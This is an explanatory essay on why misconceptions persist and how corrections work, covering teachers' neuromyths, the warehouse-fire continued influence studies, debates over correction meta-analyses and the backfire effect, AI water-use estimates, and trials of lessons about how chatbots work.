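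A study in Rousseau's review compared the two approaches within a single neuroscience course for student biology teachers. Some students wrote reflections on particular myths and read refutations of them, and their belief in those myths fell from 74% to 22%. Others took the same course but reflected only on their own learning, and their belief in neuromyths did not decline. The study didn't separate the effect of the refutations from that of the writing, and it didn't follow up with the students. The results still suggest that training protects people mainly when a teacher points out which beliefs it contradicts.

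### Believing one thing and doing another

Even a lasting correction may not change how a teacher teaches. Rousseau reports a survey in which 64% of university teachers endorsed matching teaching to learning styles. After reading evidence against it, 90% agreed the theory was flawed, but nearly a third of those who agreed still planned to take account of students' learning styles. Almost nine in ten of those who still planned to do so said that, in their experience, it helped students.

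The two answers do not quite contradict each other. Teachers may agree that a theory is too simple and still think it is partly true, and some may have taken "account for learning styles" to mean varying their lessons, which is harmless. But another study also found that most student teachers still planned to use learning styles after a correction. The researchers let them test themselves with pictures and sounds, showed them that their own results did not support the theory, and gave them a lecture on the research. The share who planned to use the method fell from 100% to 60%.

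As a measure between belief and practice, Lithander and colleagues asked people to judge the reasoning of invented learners, such as Juan, who thinks he learns through movement and so walks around and chews gum while reading a textbook. Correcting the myths improved students' judgements of these stories. In the experiment with 104 teachers, it improved beliefs after a week, at least when the correction came with an explanation, but not judgements of the stories. The comparison with students is less secure because the researchers recruited these teachers on an online marketplace for small paid tasks and relied on their word that they taught.

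None of this shows what happens in classrooms, and Rousseau found no evidence on whether teachers taught differently after their beliefs changed. Surveys may also exaggerate the problem, since teachers who agree with a myth stated on its own are less likely to choose it when a questionnaire describes a classroom and offers sound alternatives. But in a Quebec survey that Lithander and colleagues cite, about two-thirds of the teachers who believed in learning styles said they regularly used them.

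Habit is one likely reason for the gap. In the study by Lithander and colleagues, the more a teacher said a myth had shaped their teaching, the less likely they were to give it up or to reject reasoning based on it. A refutation also discredits a teaching method but may not offer a replacement. A teacher who has planned lessons around learning styles for ten years and has a class tomorrow morning will probably use a lesson they already have.

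**A correction can also threaten people's sense of being good at their job.** Teachers who read that their methods rest on a myth may respond with anger or blame, according to a newer review by Rousseau, which the American teacher-quality organisation NCTQ summarises in *How to unlearn problematic teaching practices* (2025). Training that invited teachers to work out how research on learning could enrich their own lessons made the proven ideas seem more useful to them and the myths less so, and for many the change lasted at least two or three months. A teacher trainer writing in Learning and the Brain's *Neuromyths Are Myths, but They Aren't Neuro* prefers to replace myths without debunking them, by giving teachers a better idea to plan around, but says that no research supports this.

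Colleagues and personal experience are often more persuasive than research. When asked why they agreed with a myth, teachers mostly cited their own classrooms, their intuition or what other people had told them. Student teachers who relied on such evidence believed more myths and changed their minds less after reading refutations. But when researchers tested a refutation that quoted experienced teachers, a version that cited research worked better. Experience can also mislead. For example, a teacher who adds diagrams for the "visual learners" may see the whole class improve and credit learning styles instead of the diagrams.

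**Someone is usually selling the method as well.** Ferrero and colleagues point out that programmes such as Brain Gym take up training time and money, typically from limited public funds, and that workshops, conferences and teaching materials spread the ideas behind them. Governments have also helped spread such ideas. According to Rousseau, official study materials for teacher licensing exams in 29 American states and the District of Columbia referred to learning styles, and nearly all of these materials encouraged their use. A teacher who reads a refutation of a method might therefore still be trained in it afterwards.

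These reasons are hard to separate, because a teacher who has used a method for years is also likely to have paid for training in it and to have colleagues who like it. But the reasons do suggest why changing teachers' beliefs does little to change what they do when everything around them stays the same.

### Correcting beliefs about AI

Someone who wants to correct the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could follow the structure of a refutation text. They could write that many people believe this, that it is wrong, and that the program composes its reply from patterns it has learned, sometimes with the help of search results. It makes sense to include something to do, such as opening a cited source before relying on it, because the teaching studies suggest that people who give up an old method without getting a new one go back to the old one.

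A quiz at the end of the lesson would be a poor test of success. The Spanish teachers' misconceptions seemed corrected on the day, but not a month later. Testing people again after some weeks would help to detect forgetting and to reduce the number of answers given out of politeness. A separate test should measure what people do, for example whether they check a reference that a chatbot has invented.

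Findings about teachers may overstate or understate how hard it is to correct misconceptions about AI. Few people have built a career on the idea that a chatbot has a database, so for many a correction should be less threatening than it is for a teacher who has trained in learning styles. But people who use chatbots every day form habits, and companies advertise chatbots far more widely than anyone advertises Brain Gym. The people in these studies were also mostly students or professionals who had agreed to read the texts, whereas the public can scroll past an explanation of AI.

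A refutation text also needs a settled answer, so it doesn't suit open disputes such as whether an AI could be conscious. Facts about chatbots can change within months, whereas the facts about learning styles have barely changed while researchers have been trying to correct that myth. A reader who remembers an old refutation about chatbots well may therefore be wrong.

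## Why do corrected claims keep influencing people?

It isn't surprising that one short text fails to change the mind of a teacher who has believed in learning styles for years. But even a claim someone heard only minutes earlier can keep shaping their reasoning after they accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they have often studied it using a fictional account of a fire.

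### The warehouse fire

For *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave American students a series of short messages about an investigation into a warehouse fire. Early on, most of the students read that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. All the students wrote down what they remembered, did something unrelated for ten minutes and then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" The researchers counted the answers that fitted the story about paint and gas.

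In the second of two experiments, 81 students read one of four versions. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, never corrected | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
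| Petrol-soaked rags only | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. When the messages also pointed to arson, the number of answers about paint and gas fell most of the way to the level among students who had never heard of the paint. That level isn't zero, probably because the researchers also counted answers that blamed carelessness, which anyone might suggest as a cause of a warehouse fire. But students who had read about the paint kept mentioning it about as often, whatever they read afterwards.

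In the first experiment, one group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this, but they rarely used it to explain the fire. So a false claim seems to keep its influence because it explains something, not just because people remember it.

When asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of the students in the first experiment, including those who saw no correction, blamed the paint and gas. Yet 65% had referred to these materials somewhere in their answers without questioning them. A poll that asked only the direct question would have missed most of the claim's influence.

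In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested whether people keep relying on a false claim because they drew conclusions from it before it was corrected. If so, an immediate correction should work better than a late one. It didn't, so people must have been drawing new conclusions from the claim after learning that it was false.

The students might reasonably have suspected that the first report was right, because without the paint nothing in the story explained the explosions and toxic fumes. The effect is less reliable outside stories of this kind. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports three experiments on false allegations about a person, which gave no conclusive evidence that an allegation kept affecting people's opinion of that person after it was withdrawn. One possible reason is that removing one fact from a list about a person doesn't leave the others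 unexplained, as removing the cause from a story does.

### A gap in the story or a failure to remember?

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. The first is that people who read about an event build a mental model of how its causes led to its results. Removing the paint from that model leaves the fire unexplained, and people often prefer a complete model with a doubtful part to an incomplete one. On this account, the arson explanation helped because it filled the gap.

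The second explanation is that people store both the false claim and its correction in memory, but a question about the fire may bring back only the claim. Recognising a claim as familiar takes less effort than remembering that a later message withdrew it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, cite evidence that the effect is stronger when people have met the claim more often, when they are older, and when more time has passed. Each of these makes the claim more familiar or the correction harder to recall.

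The explanations are compatible, and both predict that a detailed correction will work better than a bare denial, because details can fill a gap and also make the correction easier to remember. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) describes an experiment that can tell them apart. In it, 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. The report first blamed a company for dumping chemicals and later withdrew the accusation. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some readers learned who the source was just before each statement, and others only afterwards.

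If the effect arises when people try to remember, a source's credibility should affect even readers who learn of it late, because they know it by the time they make their judgements. But it affected only readers who knew it beforehand. For them, a credible accuser increased the accusation's influence, and a credible correction reduced it.

Hey and colleagues also asked readers what they made of the situation after the accusation and again after the withdrawal. The more the accusation still influenced the second set of answers, the more people relied on it at the end. This is good evidence that much of the lasting influence arises while people are reading. The study can't rule out a role for memory, because everyone took the test soon after reading and had little time to forget. Some of the benefit of a credible correction also did not come through changes in readers' measured understanding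 of the event, which the mental-model explanation can't account for.

Refutation texts may work partly because they replace the false explanation with a correct one, which a bare denial does not do. If so, many people who are told only that a chatbot has no database would continue to reason as if it had one.

### How well do corrections work on average?

A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled the results of earlier studies on correcting false claims about science. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims "were, on average, not successful". After they fixed some coding mistakes, the average effect over 75 studies was 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11), with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.26, so an effect of zero was plausible.

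But zero did not mean that corrections did nothing. Suppose that people who never saw a false claim rate it *b*₀ on average, people who saw it rate it *b*₁, and people who saw it and then a correction rate it *b*₂. The correction has lowered belief by *b*₁ − *b*₂, and *b*₂ − *b*₀ of the false claim's effect remains. Chan and Albarracín counted the first quantity as positive and the second as negative, and averaged them together. With one of each, the average is

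[(*b*₁ − *b*₂) − (*b*₂ − *b*₀)] / 2 = (*b*₀ + *b*₁)/2 − *b*₂.

If the ratings out of 100 are 20 without the false claim, 60 with it and 40 after the correction, the correction has removed 20 points and left 20, and the average is zero. The average is zero whenever a correction undoes exactly half of the harm. *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025) compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. It would be a mistake to average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had failed.

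Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection. Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, put the effect of a correction, measured alone, at *d* = 0.39. Simmons used a different statistical model on the same data and got 0.48, and −0.39 for the remaining effect of the false claims. These figures imply that corrections removed a little over half of the harm, but Simmons warns against taking them at face value because the studies differ so much from one another.

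Chan and Albarracín defend their method, and some of their reasons are good. Only 28% of the experiments measured both quantities, so using just one would have meant throwing away data. They also found signs that researchers who study corrections tend not to publish corrections that failed, while researchers who study persistence tend not to publish cases where little persisted. These biases pull in opposite directions, so combining the results may partly cancel them. Chan and Albarracín add that they never said corrections had no effect, but a reader of their 2023 summary could easily have thought so. Butler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and counted 18 that cited the study as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and agreed about only six.

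In the 2023 meta-analysis, corrections worked better when they were detailed, when people were already familiar with both sides of the issue, and when the issue was not politically polarised. An earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, which was not limited to science, found much larger effects of correction, between 1.14 and 1.33. Corrections may be less effective when people already hold views on the subject, as they often do about vaccines or the climate but not about a fictional warehouse.

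Ecker and colleagues recommend that a correction give the facts, ideally with another explanation for whatever the false claim explained. It should repeat the false claim only once, after a warning, and show why it is wrong. A source that people trust helps, and trust may matter more than expertise. The order of the parts seems to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments which suggest that a correction with the right elements works about equally well in different formats.

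### The backfire effect

For some years, many people thought that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reported four experiments in which people read mock news articles containing a politician's misleading claim, some with a correction. One experiment used the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who read one. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

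A plausible explanation was that people whose political identity is at stake argue against a correction in their heads and come up with new reasons for what they already believed. The idea spread well beyond political science, and journalists began to warn that facts don't change minds.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. They first showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics, according to an early draft reported by the journalism institute Poynter (2016). Beliefs backfired only on the Iraqi weapons, and even that depended on the correction's wording. For the final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), they tested more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, chosen because they were polarised enough for backfire to be likely. They found no correction that triggered it.

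Political loyalty made some difference. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 96% of issues among moderates, 85% among liberals and 83% among conservatives. The participants were people who do small paid tasks online, and they may read a correction more carefully than someone scrolling through the news. This could make corrections look more effective than they are, but it probably would not hide a backfire effect, since people have to read a correction before they can argue with it.

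The small backfire effect among Spanish teachers is a doubtful exception. Ecker and colleagues find that corrections don't generally spread myths to people who had never heard them.

In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) shows how later research and media coverage exaggerated his finding of backfire effects, and concludes that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He argues that false beliefs last because these gains often fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the false claim. He would rather reduce that repetition, and stop false claims from becoming part of a group's identity, than rely on giving the public more information.

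The effects of corrections fade at different rates. Ecker and colleagues cite some that lasted several weeks and others that wore off sooner, and they advise people who correct false claims to be ready to repeat the correction. The results with refutation texts were just as mixed.

### A bottle of water per reply

One of the most repeated claims about AI is that each chatbot reply uses a bottle of water. This claim is harder to correct than the one about the warehouse because it began as a serious estimate and the right figure depends on what you count.

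Data centres use water because computers turn electricity into heat, and many sites get rid of the heat by evaporating water. Many power stations also evaporate water when they generate the electricity. The water used for one reply is therefore

*W* = *E* × (*s* + *r* × *g*),

where *E* is the energy that the servers use for the reply, *s* is the water evaporated at the data centre for each unit of that energy, *g* is the water used to generate a unit of electricity, and *r* is the ratio of the data centre's total electricity use to that of its servers.

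The bottle comparison comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues. They estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, used half a litre of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length replies, depending on when and where it ran. For an average American data centre, they assumed that the servers used 0.004 kilowatt-hours per reply and that the whole data centre used 1.17 times as much electricity as its servers. They put water use at 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of server electricity at the data centre, and 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour generated at the power station. This gives 2.2 millilitres per reply at the data centre and 14.7 at the power station, or about 17 in all, so a half-litre bottle would cover about 30 replies.

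In September 2024 the *Washington Post*, working with Ren, published a much higher figure of 519 millilitres of water, slightly more than a bottle, for a 100-word email written by GPT-4. The calculation used 0.14 kilowatt-hours of energy per email, 35 times the 2023 assumption, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's energy use, so the number was an outside estimate.

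Company figures from 2025 are far lower. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours and 0.32 millilitres of water, but he did not explain what the figures covered. In August, Google published its method and reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours and 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. Google counted idle machines and cooling as well as the chips doing the work, but left out model training, image and video requests, and the water used to generate the electricity. Mistral, a French developer, had reported in July that a reply of about a page used 45 millilitres, based on a life-cycle analysis, which looks beyond the data centre. The companies' figures are therefore not comparable.

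Ren and other researchers objected that Google's figure of five drops of water per median prompt was misleading because it left out the water used by power stations. The objection is fair. At the American average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the 0.24 watt-hours of electricity for a median prompt takes about 0.75 millilitres of water. Adding Google's 0.26 millilitres gives roughly one millilitre, four times the published figure. A half-litre bottle would then cover about 500 median prompts, compared with about 1,900 based on Google's figure.

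Critics of the popular claim, such as the writer Andy Masley, call the whole issue of AI's water use fake. They are right about the bottle, at least for an ordinary text reply in 2025. Even counting the water used by power stations, the newspaper's figure is about 500 times too high for Google's median prompt. But a median is a poor guide to the heaviest uses. At the same rates, half a litre corresponds to about 120 watt-hours, which an AI agent working for hours on a task might well use. Figures per reply also can't show whether data centres strain a particular town's water supply.

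None of the correction experiments described above tested the bottle claim, so we can only use them to predict how people would respond to a correction of it. People told only that the claim is a myth would still not know how much water a reply uses, and they might keep the bottle as their best guess. A better correction would give a figure, such as about a millilitre for a typical text prompt, and explain that the bottle came from a much higher estimate of the energy used by an older model. To test it, researchers could ask people for their own estimate before the correction, straight afterwards and a month later. They should also ask an indirect question, such as whether a friend who wants to save water should give up chatbots, because the students who read about the warehouse fire rarely blamed the paint when asked directly.

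## Does teaching people how AI works correct their beliefs?

Most researchers who test lessons about AI measure how much people trust it, how well they use it or how much they think they know about it. Few ask people to explain how it works before and after the lesson, although that is the most direct way to check whether a misconception has gone. Pope and Tedre (2026) did so in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university, reported in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*.

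### Training a tiny model

Pope and Tedre built the Little Language Machine, a web page where students can train a language model on an ordinary laptop. A student chooses some text, such as children's stories or the works of Shakespeare, and the page shows whether there is enough of it. The student then picks a model with a few million weights (GPT-3 had 175 billion) and starts training. At first the model produces random characters. As the error shown on the screen falls, the output becomes more coherent, usually within minutes. The student can type a prompt at any stage, or start again with different text.

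Students did this activity as homework, before the course had covered machine learning. Before and after the activity, they answered two open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is wrong, implausible or nonsensical. In all, 162 students completed every step and agreed to take part.

Pope and Tedre counted 37 mentions of misconceptions before the homework and 10 afterwards. Students thought, for example, that the model had searched the web badly or mistranslated an English result into Finnish. Whether it is still a misconception to think the model searched the web depends on the product. The share of students who blamed the training data, for being too small or biased, for example, rose from 13% to 38%.

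The rise is too large to be chance, although Pope and Tedre's significance test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. The usual test for paired answers uses only the students who changed their minds. If *b* students took up the explanation and *c* students dropped it,

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

About 21 students blamed the data before and 62 after, so the number who took up the idea (*b*) exceeds the number who dropped it (*c*) by about 41. If all 21 had dropped it, *b* + *c* would reach its maximum of 83, so *z* is at least 4.5, above the conventional significance threshold of 2.

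The study had no control group, so it doesn't show that the exercise caused the change. Students may have looked up the answer, talked to each other or thought harder the second time. They had also just used a page that warned them when they had too little data, which made the data an obvious thing to blame. Pope and Tedre sorted the open answers themselves, using categories they had developed from those answers, and didn't test the students again later.

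Some of the new answers are also only partly right. Students often wrote that the training text was too small or the training too short. That is a good explanation for why a model on a laptop produces nonsense, but not for why a commercial chatbot, which has learned from a vast amount of text, invents a court case. These students may have formed the kind of hybrid belief that Vosniadou's account predicts, applying a scientific idea to a case it doesn't fit.

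Still, there are good reasons why training a model might work better than hearing about it. The small model runs on the student's own machine and has nothing to search. It produces nonsense at first and sentences after more training, whereas a database doesn't improve with practice. Watching this gives students a reason to doubt that a chatbot looks things up, and an example of the new category that, on Chi's account, they need. But Pope and Tedre didn't compare the exercise with a written explanation, so we can't tell from their results whether it works better than reading one.

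### Doing or reading?

A larger study, *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 605 American adults to an interactive tutorial about AI, a static version of it, or no tutorial. Each tutorial covered one of four topics: language models, fairness, diversity, or how the choices behind a dataset shape the results. Before and after, participants read about realistic cases, such as companies using AI to screen job applicants, and had to spot the problem and choose a remedy.

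After allowing for people's starting scores, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in AI literacy between people who took an interactive tutorial and people who took a static one or none. They still conclude that interactive tutorials improve AI literacy, because people who took one scored significantly higher afterwards on three of the four topics. But the group with no tutorial improved too. On the topic of datasets, its score rose 12 points, from 46% to 58%, while the interactive group's rose 14 points, from 53% to 67%. Without a control group, the whole 14-point gain would have looked like an effect of the tutorial.

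The results were worst for language models, where some scores fell in all three groups. The study had only about 50 people for each topic and format, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Its questions were also about the harms of AI rather than how a chatbot produces a reply. It therefore doesn't contradict the Finnish result, but it does show how easily people improve on a second test.

*Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compares learning by experience with instruction. AI literacy scores rose in both groups, from 3.64 to 3.86 with instruction and from 3.49 to 3.62 with experience. The two methods may be good for different things, since only the experience group improved in knowledge of their own thinking and only the instruction group became more positive about AI.

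### Feeling better informed

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 American adults played the part of a language model in training. They guessed the next token, copied good answers and chose between two responses, while the screen showed their error or reward changing. Another 133 people watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. The role-players then rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4.

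People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to what they know. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated themselves and took a test. The correlation between ratings and test scores was 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156), so the ratings explained about 0.3% of the variation in scores. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating scale, but Fan and colleagues also used a short form of that scale. Their result therefore shows that the role-play made people feel better informed, but not whether it corrected their beliefs.

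An explanation can make people more confident without changing what they believe. In the first experiment of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings of a language model's mental capacities than people who watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). But the ratings of the three video groups combined were about the same as those of the no-video group. If the same happens with beliefs about how chatbots work, a short lesson could leave someone more confident in the same misconception.

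Trust, another common measure, also reveals little about beliefs. In the role-play study, trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, perhaps because the history video also discussed AI's limitations. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that messages about the risks of asking chatbots for health information reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations. But the messages mainly helped people who already scored well on a test of AI knowledge feel more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. People who scored lower generally trusted chatbots less without gaining that confidence.

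### Using chatbots more carefully

Lessons have changed how people use chatbots, although not always for the better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and practised improving prompts and checking replies. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out something important.

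In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the flawed prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who hadn't. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better marks. However, the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the second session. They didn't test what the pupils believed about chatbots, and the workshop mixed explanation with practice, so the practice alone may have produced the gains.

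The role-players in Fan's study were also harder to persuade. Afterwards everyone talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among the role-players (95% interval 4% to 65%). That isn't the same as 42% fewer people. If half of the comparison group had given in, odds 42% lower would mean about 37% of the role-players. The role-play also included examples of manipulation and persuasive writing, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from learning how models work. (A warning just before a conversation, as tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), need not explain how models work at all.)

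Reading a text about how ChatGPT works didn't significantly reduce students' reliance on its wrong suggestions in Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. The text, which also covered ChatGPT's limitations and how to use it properly, was given to a randomly chosen group of students in their last year of high school. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. According to a summary by the University of Warwick, students who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions.

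### Does explaining AI spoil the magic?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. Many people expect the opposite. In an online survey of 301 people, 64% predicted that those who understand AI would be keenest to use it, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

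In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. Students with ten more right answers scored about half a point lower on this five-point scale. The pattern held in larger samples of adults and in a comparison of 27 countries.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more enthusiastic about it because it seems magical to them. When a program writes a love poem, they assume that the task needs something human, can't see how a machine could do it and feel awe. People who know about training data and pattern matching feel less awe. In the researchers' data, feelings of magic and awe statistically accounted for the link between low literacy and enthusiasm. People with low literacy were more enthusiastic even though they thought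 AI less capable and less ethical, and feared its effects on humanity more.

If the explanation is right, the link should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The seventh study tested this with 1,006 people. People who knew less about AI were more willing to leave decisions to an algorithm for tasks such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were more willing to do so for tasks such as checking a news outlet's facts.

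Careless respondents could produce a similar pattern, since people who click at random do badly on tests and give middling ratings. Those ratings would be more favorable to AI than attentive people's where attentive people wanted a human, and less favorable where they were happy with AI. The seventh study admitted only people who passed two attention checks, which makes this explanation less likely. In the student study, 41.9% failed an attention check, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

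A bigger problem with applying these results to misconceptions is that the 25-question test used in three of the studies has no questions about how a chatbot produces an answer. It covers topics such as online passwords, deepfakes and American medical privacy law, so someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database could get full marks.

Tully and colleagues suggest that demystifying AI might make it less appealing, but they measured what people knew without trying to change it, and they say the effect of teaching still needs testing. The nearest evidence suggests the opposite. People who watched the machine video, which explained how language models generate text, felt more positive about them than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. The five-minute video may have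 been too short to make AI seem less magical, or people may like a technology more once they have some idea how it works.

Other research also makes it unlikely that knowledge simply lowers enthusiasm. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes novices as prone to reject AI outright, people with moderate knowledge as the best judges of when to trust it, and very heavy users as at risk of relying on it too much. Losing some enthusiasm isn't always bad either. It probably benefits a student who stops handing in a chatbot's essays because they no longer seem miraculous, but not a patient who stops using a good translation tool.

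### Learning the wrong lesson from "it predicts words"

Overcorrection happens when learning something true about AI leads someone to underestimate what it can do. For example, someone who learns that a model "predicts the next word" may conclude that "it's just autocomplete". Lin recommends that anyone describing what a model can do also name the tools and settings around it, and ask how its behaviour changes when it can use them. A teacher could show a class the same model answering a question with and without a search tool, though Lin doesn't test whether that helps.

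The students who ignored more of ChatGPT's correct suggestions are the best evidence that overcorrection happens, though they may just have become more cautious about everything. How much such caution costs depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose it is right in a share *c* of cases, and a person accepts a share *h* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones. The share of answers that the person handles badly is

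*E* = *c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*f*.

A lesson might lower people's acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and of right answers by 1 point. If the chatbot is right half the time, as in Puppart and Aru's trial, *E* falls by 4.5 points. If it is right 95% of the time, *E* rises by about half a point. So a lesson that looks good in an experiment with many wrong answers may do slight harm in ordinary use. However, accepting one wrong answer about a medicine can be worse than ignoring many right ones.

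The French workshop seems to have avoided this. Its pupils accepted good prompts almost as often as other pupils (74.4% against 79.2%, a difference that could be chance), and they became better at telling good answers from bad ones. Fan's role-players are harder to judge. Of those who said when they would use AI, 44.4% named finding information, compared with 50.5% of those who had watched the video. This caution is sensible with a model that can't search the web, but possibly excessive with a chatbot that can and that links to its sources.

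None of these studies directly tested whether people who learn about word prediction go on to underestimate AI. Researchers could ask people to predict which tasks on a list a current chatbot can do, including some it can, such as writing a working program, and some it can't, such as recalling a conversation it has no record of. People who understand AI better should make better predictions about both kinds of task. If they improved only on the tasks the chatbot can't do, the lesson would have just made them more pessimistic about AI.

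### What carries over from neuromyths?

Research on neuromyths suggests that general courses don't correct a particular myth unless a teacher points out that the material contradicts it. Zhao's tutorial on language models fits that pattern, but the Finnish exercise doesn't. Nobody appears to have told the Finnish students that a model doesn't search the web, yet most mentions of this misconception disappeared. Perhaps watching a model learn was enough to correct it. Or perhaps many of the students had only been guessing, and any better explanation would have replaced the guess.

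In Spain, teachers' belief fell even in misconceptions they had read nothing about, just as Zhao's untaught group did better on the second test. Studies of AI lessons therefore need a control group, because people may improve without being taught.

**Correcting people's beliefs about AI may not change how they use it, but few studies have measured both.** Among teachers, corrections changed beliefs more easily than they changed lesson plans. Clerc and Fan found changes in what people did but didn't test their beliefs about how chatbots work, while Pope and Tedre tested beliefs but not use.

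The largest gap in the evidence is how long these effects last. The Spanish teachers' beliefs had almost returned to their starting point after 30 days. Clerc's pupils used the chatbot two days after their workshop, and Zhao and Fan tested people in the same session. None of these studies compared a refutation text about AI with a plain explanation, although the comparison would cost little and refutation texts have worked, on average, for other subjects.

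## What happens when the correct answer changes?

A lesson about how a thrown ball moves will still be accurate in ten years, but companies change their chatbots every few months, so a careful explanation from 2023 can now give readers a misconception.

### "It doesn't look things up"

In February 2023, the World Economic Forum's *Here's how to work around ChatGPT's inaccuracies* described a common mistake. People took ChatGPT for a "super Google" that finds answers in an endless library of facts. To show that it doesn't work this way, a computer scientist asked it for books about William Henry Harrison, an obscure American president. Two of the five titles were right. When he asked again, he got a different list, again with two right, which is hard to explain if the program is reading from a database.

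He was right about ChatGPT at the time. In a July 2023 transcript that Skeptic published, a user asks ChatGPT what happened yesterday, and it replies that it has no real-time information. But other products already combined language models with search. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (9 March 2023) reported a poll in which nearly one in three people trusted AI-powered search to give factual results.

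Popular Science's *The logic behind AI chatbots like ChatGPT is surprisingly basic*, an explainer from when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, told readers that such systems "can use only what they've gleaned from the web", meaning their training text. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and the AI summaries at the top of search results also draw on web pages.

This makes some classroom answers hard to mark. In the Finnish course where students trained a tiny model, Pope and Tedre counted it as a misconception when students blamed strange output on a failed web search. Their question asked about "language models" without naming a product, and a language model can't search on its own, so strictly speaking the students were wrong. But most people use language models inside products, and if a chatbot with web search repeats an error from an unreliable page, "it searched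 badly" is a good diagnosis.

A better question would describe the product, for example a chatbot that invents a book while its web search is switched off. A student who blames the search for the invented book has the misconception.

### "They can't reliably generate new knowledge, of course"

That sentence comes from *ChatGPT and Other Language AIs Are Nothing without Humans* (Nelson, 2023), an essay that Scientific American published on 24 August 2023. Nelson argued that language models only paraphrase and remix what people have written. His "of course" suggests that he thought the point too obvious to need an argument.

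On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. For large numbers of points, the best arrangement anyone knew was a carefully scaled grid, which gives about

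*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

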